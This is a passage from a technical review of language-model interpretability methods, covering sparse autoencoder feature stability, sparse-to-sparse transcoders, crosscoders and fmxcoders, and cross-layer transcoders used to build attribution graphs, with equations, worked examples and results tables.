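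In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of them. This average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary.

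Even with this level of agreement, a path across layers could break. If a feature had a 75% chance of appearing in each dictionary, independently, it would appear in all of the next four only 32% of the time (0.75⁴), even if the model never removed it. In practice, the stable half of the features would appear in all four much more often, and the unstable ones almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues found that matches between neighbouring layers of GPT-2 were mostly between stable features. A missing link may therefore mean that the model changed the feature, or only that one SAE failed to learn it.

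Together, the unstable features cover much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not simply noise, but each SAE divides that part up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that included 20 features in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the plane but not the individual features. In GPT-2, unstable features mostly detected word fragments, punctuation and other surface patterns, and removing them had little effect on predictions. This suggests that most features that matter for prediction are stable, but the researchers did not look at reasoning features separately.

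More training data helps only up to a point. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of features met a strict matching test, compared with 29% with 50 million tokens. The paper also proves that features converge as data grows if, among other conditions, training finds the best possible dictionary and that dictionary is unique apart from the order of its features. The features in a plane show how the best dictionary can fail to be unique.

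### Sparse-to-sparse learning

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, November 2026) links features across layers during training. Its method, S2S, trains the features at one layer to predict which features will be active at the next. This allows features to change with depth, as long as the feature activations at one layer remain predictable from those at the layer before.

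S2S has one transcoder for each whole layer, including attention. Its encoder turns the state h(t) that enters layer t into a code z(t) with K active features, and its decoder predicts the state after the layer:

z(t) = TopK(W_enc(t) h(t) + b_enc(t))

ĥ(t+1) = W_dec(t) z(t) + b_dec(t)

Training has two phases. In the first, K is 64, and each transcoder learns to predict the next state by minimising ‖ĥ(t+1) − h(t+1)‖². The last transcoder learns to reproduce the model's probabilities for the next token.

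In the second phase, K falls to 32 and training runs backward from the last layer, which again learns to match the model's output. The researchers then freeze it and train the layer before it. That layer's prediction ĥ(t+1) passes through the frozen encoder of the next layer, which turns it into a predicted code ẑ(t+1). The loss compares this with the code for the real state:

‖ẑ(t+1) − z(t+1)‖²

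They repeat this until they reach the first layer. Working backward gives each layer a fixed target, which ultimately comes from a layer trained on the model's output. Training forward gave weaker steering on all eight models they tested. Keeping K at 64 in the second phase also weakened steering in GPT-2 Large, the model they used for most detailed tests.

To link features, Kaneko and colleagues use the coupling matrix

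M(t) = W_enc(t+1) · W_dec(t)

Each entry of M(t) is the dot product of the direction one feature writes at layer t and the direction another feature reads at layer t+1. A large positive entry means that activating the first feature tends to activate the second.

Because the decoder predicts the state after the layer, the matrix can include some of the layer's computation. Suppose the layer combines "Texas" (a) and "say a capital" (b) into "Austin" by the earlier formula, ReLU(a + b − 1), and the transcoder has one feature for each. If all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, the best prediction that adds up their separate effects is

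0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25

Both features would then have a coupling of 0.5 to "Austin", ignoring any rescaling. An ordinary SAE would show no coupling, because its "Texas" feature only reconstructs Texas. The S2S prediction is 0.25 when only one feature is active and 0.75 when both are, while the true values are 0 and 1. The matrix would show that both features contribute, but not that both must be active for "Austin". The transcoder could also learn a single feature for the combination, which would make the prediction exact, but the matrix would no longer show its two parts.

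The eight models have between 124 million and about 2 billion parameters. Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other methods, including crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which learn features for several layers jointly. The table shows results for GPT-2 Large.

| Method | Coupling in top five links | Sentiment shift | Change in output | Effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.231 | 0.146 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
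| TopK SAE | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.112 |
| Transcoder | 0.295 | 0.155 | 0.075 | 0.125 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.327 | 0.174 | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.344 | 0.170 | 0.067 | 0.161 |
| Crosscoder | 0.374 | 0.178 | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Shared encoder | 0.207 | 0.133 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| S2S | 0.545 | 0.197 | 0.046 | 0.229 |

The first column of results gives the share of a feature's total coupling that goes to its five strongest links. S2S had the highest share on every model, but the second phase trains for something close to this, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that such scores aren't independent evidence that the features are interpretable. A high share can also be misleading. One control, which mapped one code directly to the next, averaged 0.766 over the eight models, compared with 0.537 for S2S, yet it predicted the next layer's feature scores no better than copying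 the state forward did. S2S predicted them much better than copying (an R² of 0.587 against 0.323), so its links reflect more than the slow change of the residual stream.

The steering experiments provide more independent evidence. The researchers found features that differed between positive and negative sentences, or between true and false answers, and steered them at every layer. They adjusted the steering strength so that every method changed the model's output distribution by the same amount. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and in 12 of them it was significantly better than every other method. The exception was sentiment in Pythia 160M, where the end-to-end SAE, a method trained to preserve the model's output, did slightly better.

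In the ablation test, the researchers removed the one, two, four or eight most active features at a layer and measured how much further the output moved from the original. The average increase across all models was 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for the end-to-end SAE. Removing other active features of similar strength had a smaller effect, so the amount of activity removed does not fully explain the result.

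Neither test checks the links between layers. The steering method picks features separately at each layer and never uses the coupling matrix. The ablation test measures the effect on the model's output, not on the linked feature at the next layer. Laptev and colleagues' removal test comes closer, because it records whether removing one feature switches off the next.

Kaneko and colleagues followed some chains of links in GPT-2 Large. A feature for positive evaluations, such as "excellent performance", continued through strong links from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for what someone said and another for who said it. The researchers also had one language model describe pairs of linked features and another judge whether both descriptions matched the same concept. The second model judged that 72% of S2S pairs did, compared with 48% for the end-to-end SAE and 2% for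 random pairs. But this test counts a link as correct only if the concept stays the same, so a correct link from "Texas" to "Austin" would count as a failure.

Sentiment and truthfulness are also poor tests of reasoning across layers, because a model can represent either without combining intermediate results. A question such as the one about Dallas poses a further problem for S2S, because each transcoder reads the state at only one token position. It therefore has no access to what attention brings in from other positions, such as the bridge entity in Biran and colleagues' experiments.

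## Crosscoders, which train one dictionary on many layers

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, so researchers don't have to match separately trained dictionaries. Each feature has one activation per token, computed from all the layers, and a separate writing direction for each layer. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024, partly to find features that several layers build together or that persist through many layers. Researchers can also train a crosscoder on two models to compare them, as *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) does with a base model and a reasoning model.

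Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) found in *fmxcoders* that the activations of crosscoder features usually depend on only one or two layers. The features had appeared to combine information from many layers because most of them write to many.

### How a crosscoder combines layers

Let x₁ to x_L be the activations at L layers for the same token. The crosscoder adds up a reading from each layer to get one code z, then rebuilds every layer from that code:

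z = ReLU(E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + … + E_L x_L + c)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ, for each layer l

Training minimises the reconstruction error of all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

‖x₁ − x̂₁‖² + … + ‖x_L − x̂_L‖² + λ × the sum, over all features, of (activation × total length of the feature's writing directions)

The total length is the sum of the lengths of a feature's writing directions at each layer. If the penalty did not include this length, the crosscoder could avoid being penalized by making its activations tiny and its writing directions long.

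A crosscoder can give a feature a different direction in each layer, so it can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers, unlike the multi-layer SAE of Lawson and colleagues. In a crosscoder, activity in two layers belongs to the same feature if it occurs on the same tokens.

The earlier example of cross-layer superposition shows why this could help. The MLP blocks of layers 12 and 13 wrote along one direction with strengths of 2 and 2 for Texas, 2 and 0 for Tennessee, and 0 and 2 for cattle. If p and q are the two strengths, a crosscoder trained on both outputs can learn the feature

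Texas = ReLU(p + q − 3)

This is 1 for Texas and 0 for the other two. Two more features, ReLU(p − q − 1) and ReLU(q − p − 1), pick out Tennessee and cattle.

However, the loss does not guarantee that training will find the Texas feature. On a text about Texas, that feature has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 2 at each layer, so its penalty is 4λ. The crosscoder could instead learn one mixed feature for layer 12 (Texas or Tennessee) and another for layer 13 (Texas or cattle). Both would be active on the Texas text, and their penalties of 2λ each would add up to the same total. The two mixed features would also reconstruct the activations for all three texts equally well.

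Lindsey and colleagues chose this penalty because it makes the loss comparable to that of separate SAEs and is suited to finding layer-specific features. They also describe an alternative that treats a feature's directions at all layers as one long vector. The penalty for the Texas feature would then be only √(2² + 2²)λ ≈ 2.8λ, which favours the shared feature. A limit on the number of active features, such as BatchTopK, also favours it, because it counts as one active feature instead of two.

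### The first experiments

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for all 18 layers of a model with 18 separate SAEs. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally. The result depended on what they held constant:

- With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss.
- With the same training compute, the SAEs did better. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.
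- The crosscoder needed far fewer active features to describe all 18 layers at a given accuracy.

The last result is partly due to how the researchers counted features. A feature that persists through all 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder but up to 18 times in separate SAEs. The comparison therefore shows that the layers contain much of the same information, but not that several layers build features jointly.

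They also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers to save compute. The loss improved fairly steadily as the window widened from one layer to all 18, so no window size offered an especially good trade-off.

In another variant, the "weakly causal" crosscoder, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This crosscoder can't use later activations to explain earlier ones, so it is better suited to tracing a computation. It needed three to four times as many features to match the unrestricted version.

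A third variant read the residual stream before a single MLP block and reconstructed both that state and the block's output. Its features fell into three clear groups, with some writing only to the state before the block, some only to the output and some to both. The researchers interpret the output-only features as ones that the block had newly computed. One of these responded to words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind. Here the dictionary includes the link between specific inputs and a more general result, but only for one block. Lindsey and colleagues judged what such features represent by informal inspection.

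McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe publicly available weakly causal crosscoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each covers four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. To save compute, the researchers started training from the features of single-layer SAEs, going through the layers in order and skipping features similar to those taken from earlier layers. In a crosscoder they tracked during training, the writing directions stayed fairly close to their starting values. They take this as a sign that single-layer features are good approximations of the features a multi-layer dictionary needs. It could also mean that training settled on a solution near its starting point, and they don't report a comparison with a crosscoder trained from scratch.

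*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, states that crosscoders resolve cross-layer superposition and cites the 2024 note. The note's wording is more cautious, and measurements that Demou and colleagues published in May give further reason to doubt the claim.

### Writing to many layers but reading from few

Demou and colleagues define two measures of how evenly a feature involves the layers. Both give each layer a score and then calculate

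coherence = sum of the layers' scores / highest score

With eight layers, the result lies between 1 (only one layer matters) and 8 (all matter equally).

Norm coherence uses the length of the feature's writing direction at each layer as the score. Functional coherence uses the effect of removing a layer from the crosscoder's input. If z is the feature's normal activation and z₋ₗ is its activation when the researchers replace layer l with zeros, the layer's score is the average, over many tokens, of

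|z − z₋ₗ| / z

Suppose removing one layer changes a feature's activation by 80%, and removing any one of the other seven changes it by 10%. The scores are then 0.8 and seven 0.1s, so the functional coherence is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9. If all eight scores were equal, it would be 8. The actual formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

For a standard crosscoder trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. A typical feature writes to nearly all the layers, but its activation depends mainly on one or two.

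This is partly to be expected, because the researchers trained on the residual stream, where much of the information at one layer is still there at the next. If "Texas" is present at all eight layers, the crosscoder can read it at one of them and write it to all. The feature's low functional coherence would then be weak evidence about how many layers contain it. In the Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders, every feature reads only one layer by design, so its functional coherence is exactly 1.

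A high coherence value is ambiguous too. Suppose a feature adds up equal readings of the same persistent information from eight layers. Removing one layer lowers its activation by an eighth, so all the scores are 0.125 and the coherence is 8. Another feature might need a different contribution from each layer and switch off if any is missing. All its scores are 1, and its coherence is also 8. Only the second feature combines separate pieces of information from the layers, and telling the two apart would require the individual scores.

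### Two remedies: shared factors and hidden layers

Demou and colleagues give two reasons for the low functional coherence. A standard crosscoder learns separate weights for each layer without constraining how they relate, and its loss does not penalise a feature for relying on a single layer. Their factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder) changes both.

The first change is low-rank tensor factorisation, which builds the weights for all layers from shared parts. A crosscoder's encoder is a three-dimensional array with one number for each combination of activation dimension j, feature i and layer l. In the simpler of two versions they tried, each number is a sum of products:

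E(j, i, l) = the sum, over all r, of W(j, r) × U(i, r) × V(l, r)

Each r stands for one building block. W gives the block's direction, V gives its strength at each layer, and U gives how much each feature uses it. If a block is strong at several layers, a training step that improves a feature at one of them also changes that feature at the others.

The main version, called a tensor ring, replaces the three numbers in each product with small matrices:

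E(j, i, l) = trace(Aⱼ Bᵢ Cₗ)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Because matrix multiplication mixes rows and columns, the same layer matrix can affect different features differently. The decoder has its own factors of the same kind.

The researchers chose the matrix sizes to keep the total number of weights about the same. For Gemma 2 2B, a standard encoder has about 302 million weights (2,304 dimensions × 16,384 features × 8 layers), and the factorised one has about 301 million. Each feature still has 17,440 weights of its own, compared with 18,432 in the standard encoder. The factorisation therefore restricts each feature only slightly, and its main effect may be that training adjusts many features and layers together.

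The second change is stochastic layer masking. During training, each layer of the input has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, independently for each token, but the crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight layers. At least one layer is missing for about a third of the tokens (1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%). If a feature reads only one layer, masking that layer removes all its input and worsens the reconstruction at every layer it writes to. The feature loses only part of its input if it reads the same information from several layers.

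On Pythia-410M, neither factorisation alone nor masking a standard crosscoder raised functional coherence, but combining the two roughly doubled it, to about 4. Demou and colleagues think masking pushes features to use more layers, while the shared factors make it easier for a feature to spread to layers it does not yet use.

### Results on four language models

The main test measured how well a single feature can classify text. For each of six tasks, the researchers picked the feature that best separated the classes on training examples and tested it on new ones. The tasks included identifying a person's occupation from a biography, the topic of a news article, the language of a parliamentary text and the sentiment of a product review. The table shows the average F1 score on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of a class that the feature detects with the share of its detections that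 are correct.

| Model | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder did much worse than the SAE on three of the four models, and both fmxcoders did better than the SAE on all four. But masking always lowered the score. In a separate sweep on Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence from about 2 to about 4 and reduced F1 by up to 14 points.

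The fmxcoder without masking had the best classification scores. However, on Pythia-410M, the model for which the paper reports coherence averages, its features relied on about as few layers as those of a standard crosscoder. The better classification came from factorisation rather than from reading more layers. Sharing weights across layers may help a dictionary learn cleaner features even if each feature still gets most of its information from one layer.

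The size of the gain may also depend on how well the standard crosscoder was trained. Multiplying out the factors turns any fmxcoder into a standard crosscoder with the same directions, so a standard crosscoder could in principle match it. The standard crosscoder's lower scores therefore come from its training rather than from a limit on what it can represent. All the crosscoders used the same training settings, and each result comes from a single run. Different settings or longer training might narrow the gap.

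Kaneko and colleagues got more favourable results with standard crosscoders, which steered sentiment and truthfulness better than ordinary SAEs on all eight of their models, including Gemma 2 2B. They trained their crosscoders on a billion tokens, twice as many as Demou and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B. They also steered with many features at once, while the classification test used only the single best feature. If a crosscoder divides a concept among several features, it can do badly on the classification test and still steer well.

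Factorisation also improved reconstruction. On Gemma 2 2B, the mean squared error was 3.29 for the standard crosscoder, 2.03 for the fmxcoder without masking, and 2.07 for the fmxcoder with masking. The SAE had the lowest error, 1.58, but it reconstructs only one layer.

Demou and colleagues also report that fmxcoder features separate the classes by a much wider margin, sometimes hundreds of times wider. The margin depends on the scale of the activations, which the researchers did not fix. Doubling a feature's activations and halving the length of its writing directions doubles the margin without changing the reconstruction, so part of the difference could come from scale.

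To find out what the features represent, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the tokens that activated each one most. They had it score how much the tokens shared a meaning, such as US states, and how much they shared a surface pattern, such as punctuation. They classed a feature as semantic if it scored high on meaning and low on surface pattern, and as a surface feature if the scores were reversed. The table compares the standard crosscoder with the masked fmxcoder, each with 16,384 features.

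| Model | Semantic, standard | Semantic, fmxcoder | Surface, standard | Surface, fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,045 | 2,948 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 1,324 | 3,184 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 1,195 | 8,693 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 3,319 | 6,624 | 4,153 |

On Gemma 2 2B, the number of semantic features rose from 405 to 3,319, or from about 2% to 20% of the dictionary. On the other three models, the number of surface features also rose, so much of the change there is an increase in features with any clear pattern, whether semantic or surface. The paper gives no such counts for SAEs or for the fmxcoder without masking, so it is unclear whether factorisation or masking produced the new semantic features, or whether an SAE would have had just as many.

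The researchers compared features with very high and very low functional coherence in the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B. A feature for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for negative words such as "regret" scored 7.0, while detectors for digits and closing braces scored 1.0. These examples suggest a link between coherence and meaning, but they come from the two extremes, and the paper does not report how strong the link is across the dictionary.

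### Persistent features and successive steps

None of these tests requires the model to combine intermediate results. On Gemma 2 2B, the unmasked fmxcoder's largest gain over the SAE was in recognising languages, where F1 rose from 68.3 to 97.3. On news topics, F1 rose only from 59.9 to 63.8.

Counting semantic features does not test whether they capture reasoning. A feature that responds to "wait", "perhaps" and "however" might count as semantic, because the words all express doubt or a change of direction. But Ma and colleagues would reject it as a reasoning feature if it responded to the same words in a recipe.

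Masking could even make successive steps harder to see, because it rewards features whose information is available at several layers. Suppose the model computes "Austin" at the last of the eight layers. When masking hides that layer, the crosscoder can't read "Austin" from any other, but it might learn to predict it from "Texas" and "say a capital", which are present earlier. The "Austin" feature would then respond to those two even if the model had not yet combined them. Persistent features avoid this problem because the crosscoder can read them from another layer.

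A standard crosscoder also loses the order in which features become active, because it gives each feature a single activation for all layers. If "Texas" and "Austin" are both active on a token, the code doesn't show which came first. The lengths of a feature's writing directions show the layers where it is usually strong, but they are the same for every prompt. Weakly causal crosscoders preserve more of the order, since each feature is read at a fixed layer.

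For Gemma 2 2B, Demou and colleagues used a crosscoder on layers 9 to 16 of 26, counting from 0. The neurons that Arora and colleagues selected for the Dallas question ranged from the first layer to the last, so a crosscoder that covers only middle layers could miss the beginning and end of such a computation. Like S2S, the crosscoder also reads only one token position at a time.

A crosscoder that covers every layer still does not show how its features combine. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) examines this in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories. For every MLP neuron and token, the researchers identified the crosscoder feature that contributed most to the neuron's input. On average, that feature made up only about 30% of the total contribution, ignoring signs. When they kept only this feature at each neuron in the middle layer, the reconstruction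 lost about 90% of its benefit to the model's predictions.

The neurons therefore usually respond to several features at once, which they would need to do to combine "Texas" with "say a capital". The researchers then added a training penalty on every contribution except the largest. With a moderate penalty, the strongest feature alone preserved 63% of the benefit, up from 10%. The penalty makes the MLP easier to describe one feature at a time, but it could hide a reasoning step if the crosscoder merges "Texas" and "say a capital" into one feature.

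Testing whether the model uses a crosscoder feature is also harder than with an SAE. A standard crosscoder needs the activations of all its layers to compute feature strengths, so researchers have to run the model once to find a feature's strength and again to remove the feature. They also have to decide at which layers to remove it. If a feature has a strength of 2 and persists from layer 9 to layer 10, subtracting 2 at layer 9 also removes it from layer 10. Subtracting another 2 at layer 10 would leave it at −2.

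The Gemma Scope 2 crosscoders cover the Gemma 3 4B and 12B models that Ma and colleagues studied, so researchers could test reasoning more directly by comparing single-layer and multi-layer features on the texts from that study.

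## Cross-layer transcoders and the tracing of circuits

A crosscoder can show that "Texas" and "Austin" are both present in a model, but not how one leads to the other. For that, researchers need a circuit, which is a set of causally linked features that carries out a computation. They can build one from ordinary SAEs, but the MLP blocks between them make the links change from prompt to prompt. Transcoders replace those blocks with features, and cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) also let each feature write to several layers.

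### Linking SAE features by their effects

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. To find the features behind a behaviour, they compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using a measure of the model's preference:

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

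A feature's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the first prompt but the feature is set to its value on the second. Suppose a feature for plural nouns is 0 on "The teacher" and 2 on "The teachers". If setting it to 2 on the first prompt raises m by 3, its indirect effect is 3.

Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimate it by multiplying the change in the feature by the slope of m, which they can compute for all features in a single backward pass. If the slope is 1.4, the estimate is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. The slope can change between the feature's two values, so in their experiments they averaged it over ten points in that range. They estimate the links between features in a similar way and keep the features and links with the largest effects. They also include each SAE's error term in the circuit.

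On four kinds of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, while a circuit of raw neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because each error term counts as one unit even though it is a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance.

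For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers raised the threshold until only 86 units remained, few enough to label by hand. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and others detected the start of the relative clause. The model then moved the information about the subject to the end of the clause, where further features promoted the matching verb form. This 86-unit circuit preserved only 21% of the model's performance.

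### How a transcoder fixes the links

The links in such a circuit hold only for the prompts that produced them. The MLP block from an earlier example shows why. It computes

Austin = ReLU(Texas + capital − 1)

Turning on "Texas" raises "Austin" from 0 to 1 when "capital" is 1, but has no effect when "capital" is 0. The strength of the link from "Texas" to "Austin" is therefore 0 on some prompts and 1 on others, so an average of 0.5 would be wrong for every prompt. In a real MLP block, one SAE feature may affect very many neurons, each with its own threshold.

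Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this problem by replacing the block. A transcoder has the same form as a basic SAE with an L1 penalty, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each feature therefore reads one direction before the block and writes another after it. If feature i has the activation zᵢ and the writing direction dᵢ, its direct contribution to a later feature j with the reading direction eⱼ is

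zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The product in parentheses comes from the transcoders' weights and is the same for every prompt, so only zᵢ depends on the text. In the example, "Austin" becomes a transcoder feature that adds up its inputs and subtracts 1. "Texas" now contributes 1 whenever it is active, with or without "capital". "Austin" still needs both inputs to switch on, but that condition is now part of the feature, where researchers can inspect it.

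Fixed links between features let researchers study a feature without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues traced the inputs of one feature in GPT-2 small to features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening parenthesis, and guessed that it responded to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The texts that activated it most confirmed the guess. Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features.

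The links between features are fixed only where information stays at one token position. Information moves between positions through attention, whose weights change with every prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to an image-generating model, describes the same restriction.

### From one layer to many

With a separate transcoder at each layer, a feature that persists through the model still appears as a chain of near-copies. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, reduce this repetition with a CLT. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream that the MLP at layer ℓ reads, the CLT computes

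a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The second line approximates the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up what the features of every layer up to ℓ write to it. In the earlier example of cross-layer superposition, the MLPs of layers 12 and 13 each wrote "Texas" with a strength of 2. A single CLT feature that reads at layer 12 can write both parts.

Training minimises the reconstruction error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty:

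λ × the sum, over all features, of tanh(s × activation × joint length)

The joint length is the length of the single vector formed by joining a feature's writing directions end to end, as in the alternative crosscoder penalty, and s is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only a little larger for a strongly active feature than for a moderately active one.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs many more weights than a set of per-layer transcoders. Features at the first layer need a decoder for every layer, those at the second layer need one fewer, and so on. A model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, therefore needs 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 decoders, compared with 26 for per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for this model would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million features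 for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours. They still found that CLTs used compute at least as efficiently as per-layer transcoders, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach the same quality.

The main benefit of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced one seven-link path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced this chain with features at layer 1. Such chains may exist because the residual stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to repeatedly amplify old information to keep it readable.

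### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues first ran a model with CLT reconstructions in place of all its MLP outputs. With their largest CLT, an 18-layer research model kept the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. They chose prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Small errors at each layer add up, so this substitute is too inaccurate for tracing individual answers.

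They therefore build a more exact substitute for each prompt and turn it into an attribution graph:

1. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, along with the numbers by which it rescales the stream before each block. They hold both fixed, so that attention and rescaling become linear operations.
2. They replace each MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction plus the error term. On this prompt, the substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model.
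3. They compute the links. A link's strength is the activation of the earlier feature times the combined weight of all direct routes from its writing directions to the later feature's reading direction. These routes run through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Prompt tokens and error terms also have outgoing links, but error terms have no incoming ones.
4. They prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the answer.
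5. They group similar features by hand and test the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

Suppose "say Austin" has three inputs. "Texas" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, so its link is 1. "Say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, so its link is 1.2. The third input, an error term, adds −0.2. The links sum to 2, which is the value of "say Austin" before its threshold applies. The links add exactly because everything between the features is now linear.

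For pruning, the method ignores signs and converts each feature's incoming links to shares. Here "Texas" has 1/2.4 or 42%, "say a capital" 50% and the error term 8%. If "say Austin" supplies half of the input to the answer, "Texas" has 21% of the influence by this route. If the matrix A contains all such shares, the total influence over routes of every length is

A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers routes with two links, A³ routes with three, and so on. Keeping about 80% of the influence typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes and a five-hundredth of the links. A pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes.

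As with crosscoder features, changing a CLT feature at every layer it writes to could count the same effect several times. For the final tests, the researchers therefore computed the altered MLP outputs in advance and inserted them up to a chosen layer. To change the answer, they often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values rather than to zero, perhaps because the graph contained only part of the mechanism.

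### How a model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The graph shows several paths working in parallel, rather than a procedure of adding the digits and carrying the one.

One path estimates the sum. Features for the rough size of each number, such as "about 30" and "about 59", lead to a feature for sums of about 92. Another path finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for this pair of digits, which activates features for sums that end in 5. Near the end of the model, the paths combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

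The pair feature is more than a detour, because no single feature can detect a sum directly from the separate digits. Suppose a feature adds a contribution p from the first digit to a contribution q from the second and switches on above some threshold. Whatever the contributions are,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its total input across those two sums equals its total input across 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it would also be above the threshold for at least one of these incorrect sums. The pair features provide the intermediate step needed to avoid this.

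Interventions supported the idea that the paths are separate. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features weakened the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, which fits the explanation because it keeps the correct tens digit and has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, when 6 + 6 would suggest a final 2. The experiments show that the last digit and the size depend on different features, but they don't let researchers predict the exact wrong answer.

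The researchers could also check their labels for addition features by testing every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. One feature was for the pair 6 and 9, but from text examples alone they had thought it detected sums ending in 5. Labels for vaguer concepts can't be checked this way and may be less reliable.

The graph could also miss a more general method behind these features, as Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues discuss in a 2025 review of circuit research. They cite evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show many features for particular combinations of inputs. Sparse training rewards a dictionary for preserving information but not geometry, so the dictionary may split a smooth structure into separate cases. A graph for 36 + 59 records one calculation, and researchers have to compare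 many graphs to find the general rule.

### How much the graphs explain

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The one for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the prompt through features. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important feature comes from something other than an error term. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph from per-layer transcoders for the same prompt scored 0.37 and 0.78.

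Neither score measures whether the original model works the same way as the graph, so the researchers tested this separately. They ablated features from 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graphs' predictions. They also applied the same perturbations to the original model and its substitute. The effects were similar in direction one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but differed much more after further layers. The graphs are therefore least reliable for effects that pass through many layers, which matter most for multi-step reasoning.

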